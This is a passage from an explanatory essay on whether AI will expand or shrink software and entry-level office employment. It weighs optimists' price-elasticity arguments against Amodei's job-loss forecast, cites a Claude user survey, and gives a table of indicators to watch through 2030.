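Optimism about software jobs depends on demand being sensitive to price. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains how employment in exposed fields may grow as the price of the work falls. Martin Alderson applies the same idea to software, arguing that firms have a backlog of unbuilt applications. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, those who delegated the most to Claude were the most hopeful about their pay and job security, while early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. The survey reached people who still had some use for Claude at work, and about 30% of them were in computing or mathematical jobs, so it probably missed many people whom AI had already hurt.

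The best-known pessimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Hong and colleagues expect a more gradual change, in which people hand over each task once a model meets the full standard for it. Koren and colleagues are pessimistic about open source unless its funding changes.

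| What to watch | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | Narrows | Keeps widening | 19% in June 2026, from 15% a year earlier |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Keep their jobs or gain | Begin to lose them too | No comparable gap |
| Freelance orders as agents improve | Rise, at lower prices | Fall faster than prices | Fewer posts for replaceable work by 2023 |
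| New open-source packages | Keep growing | Fall as authors' income dries up | Rust packages up 123% a year |

Amodei's forecast can be checked by May 2030. American employment has grown since 2022, so most of the fall he described would have to come in the next three and a half years. The first row is harder for the optimists to explain, because software has been cheaper for long enough that firms with a backlog should have begun hiring juniors to work through it. They can answer that firms are using the senior developers they already have. If so, a shortage of senior developers will appear later, when the current ones retire and too few juniors have had the practice to replace them.
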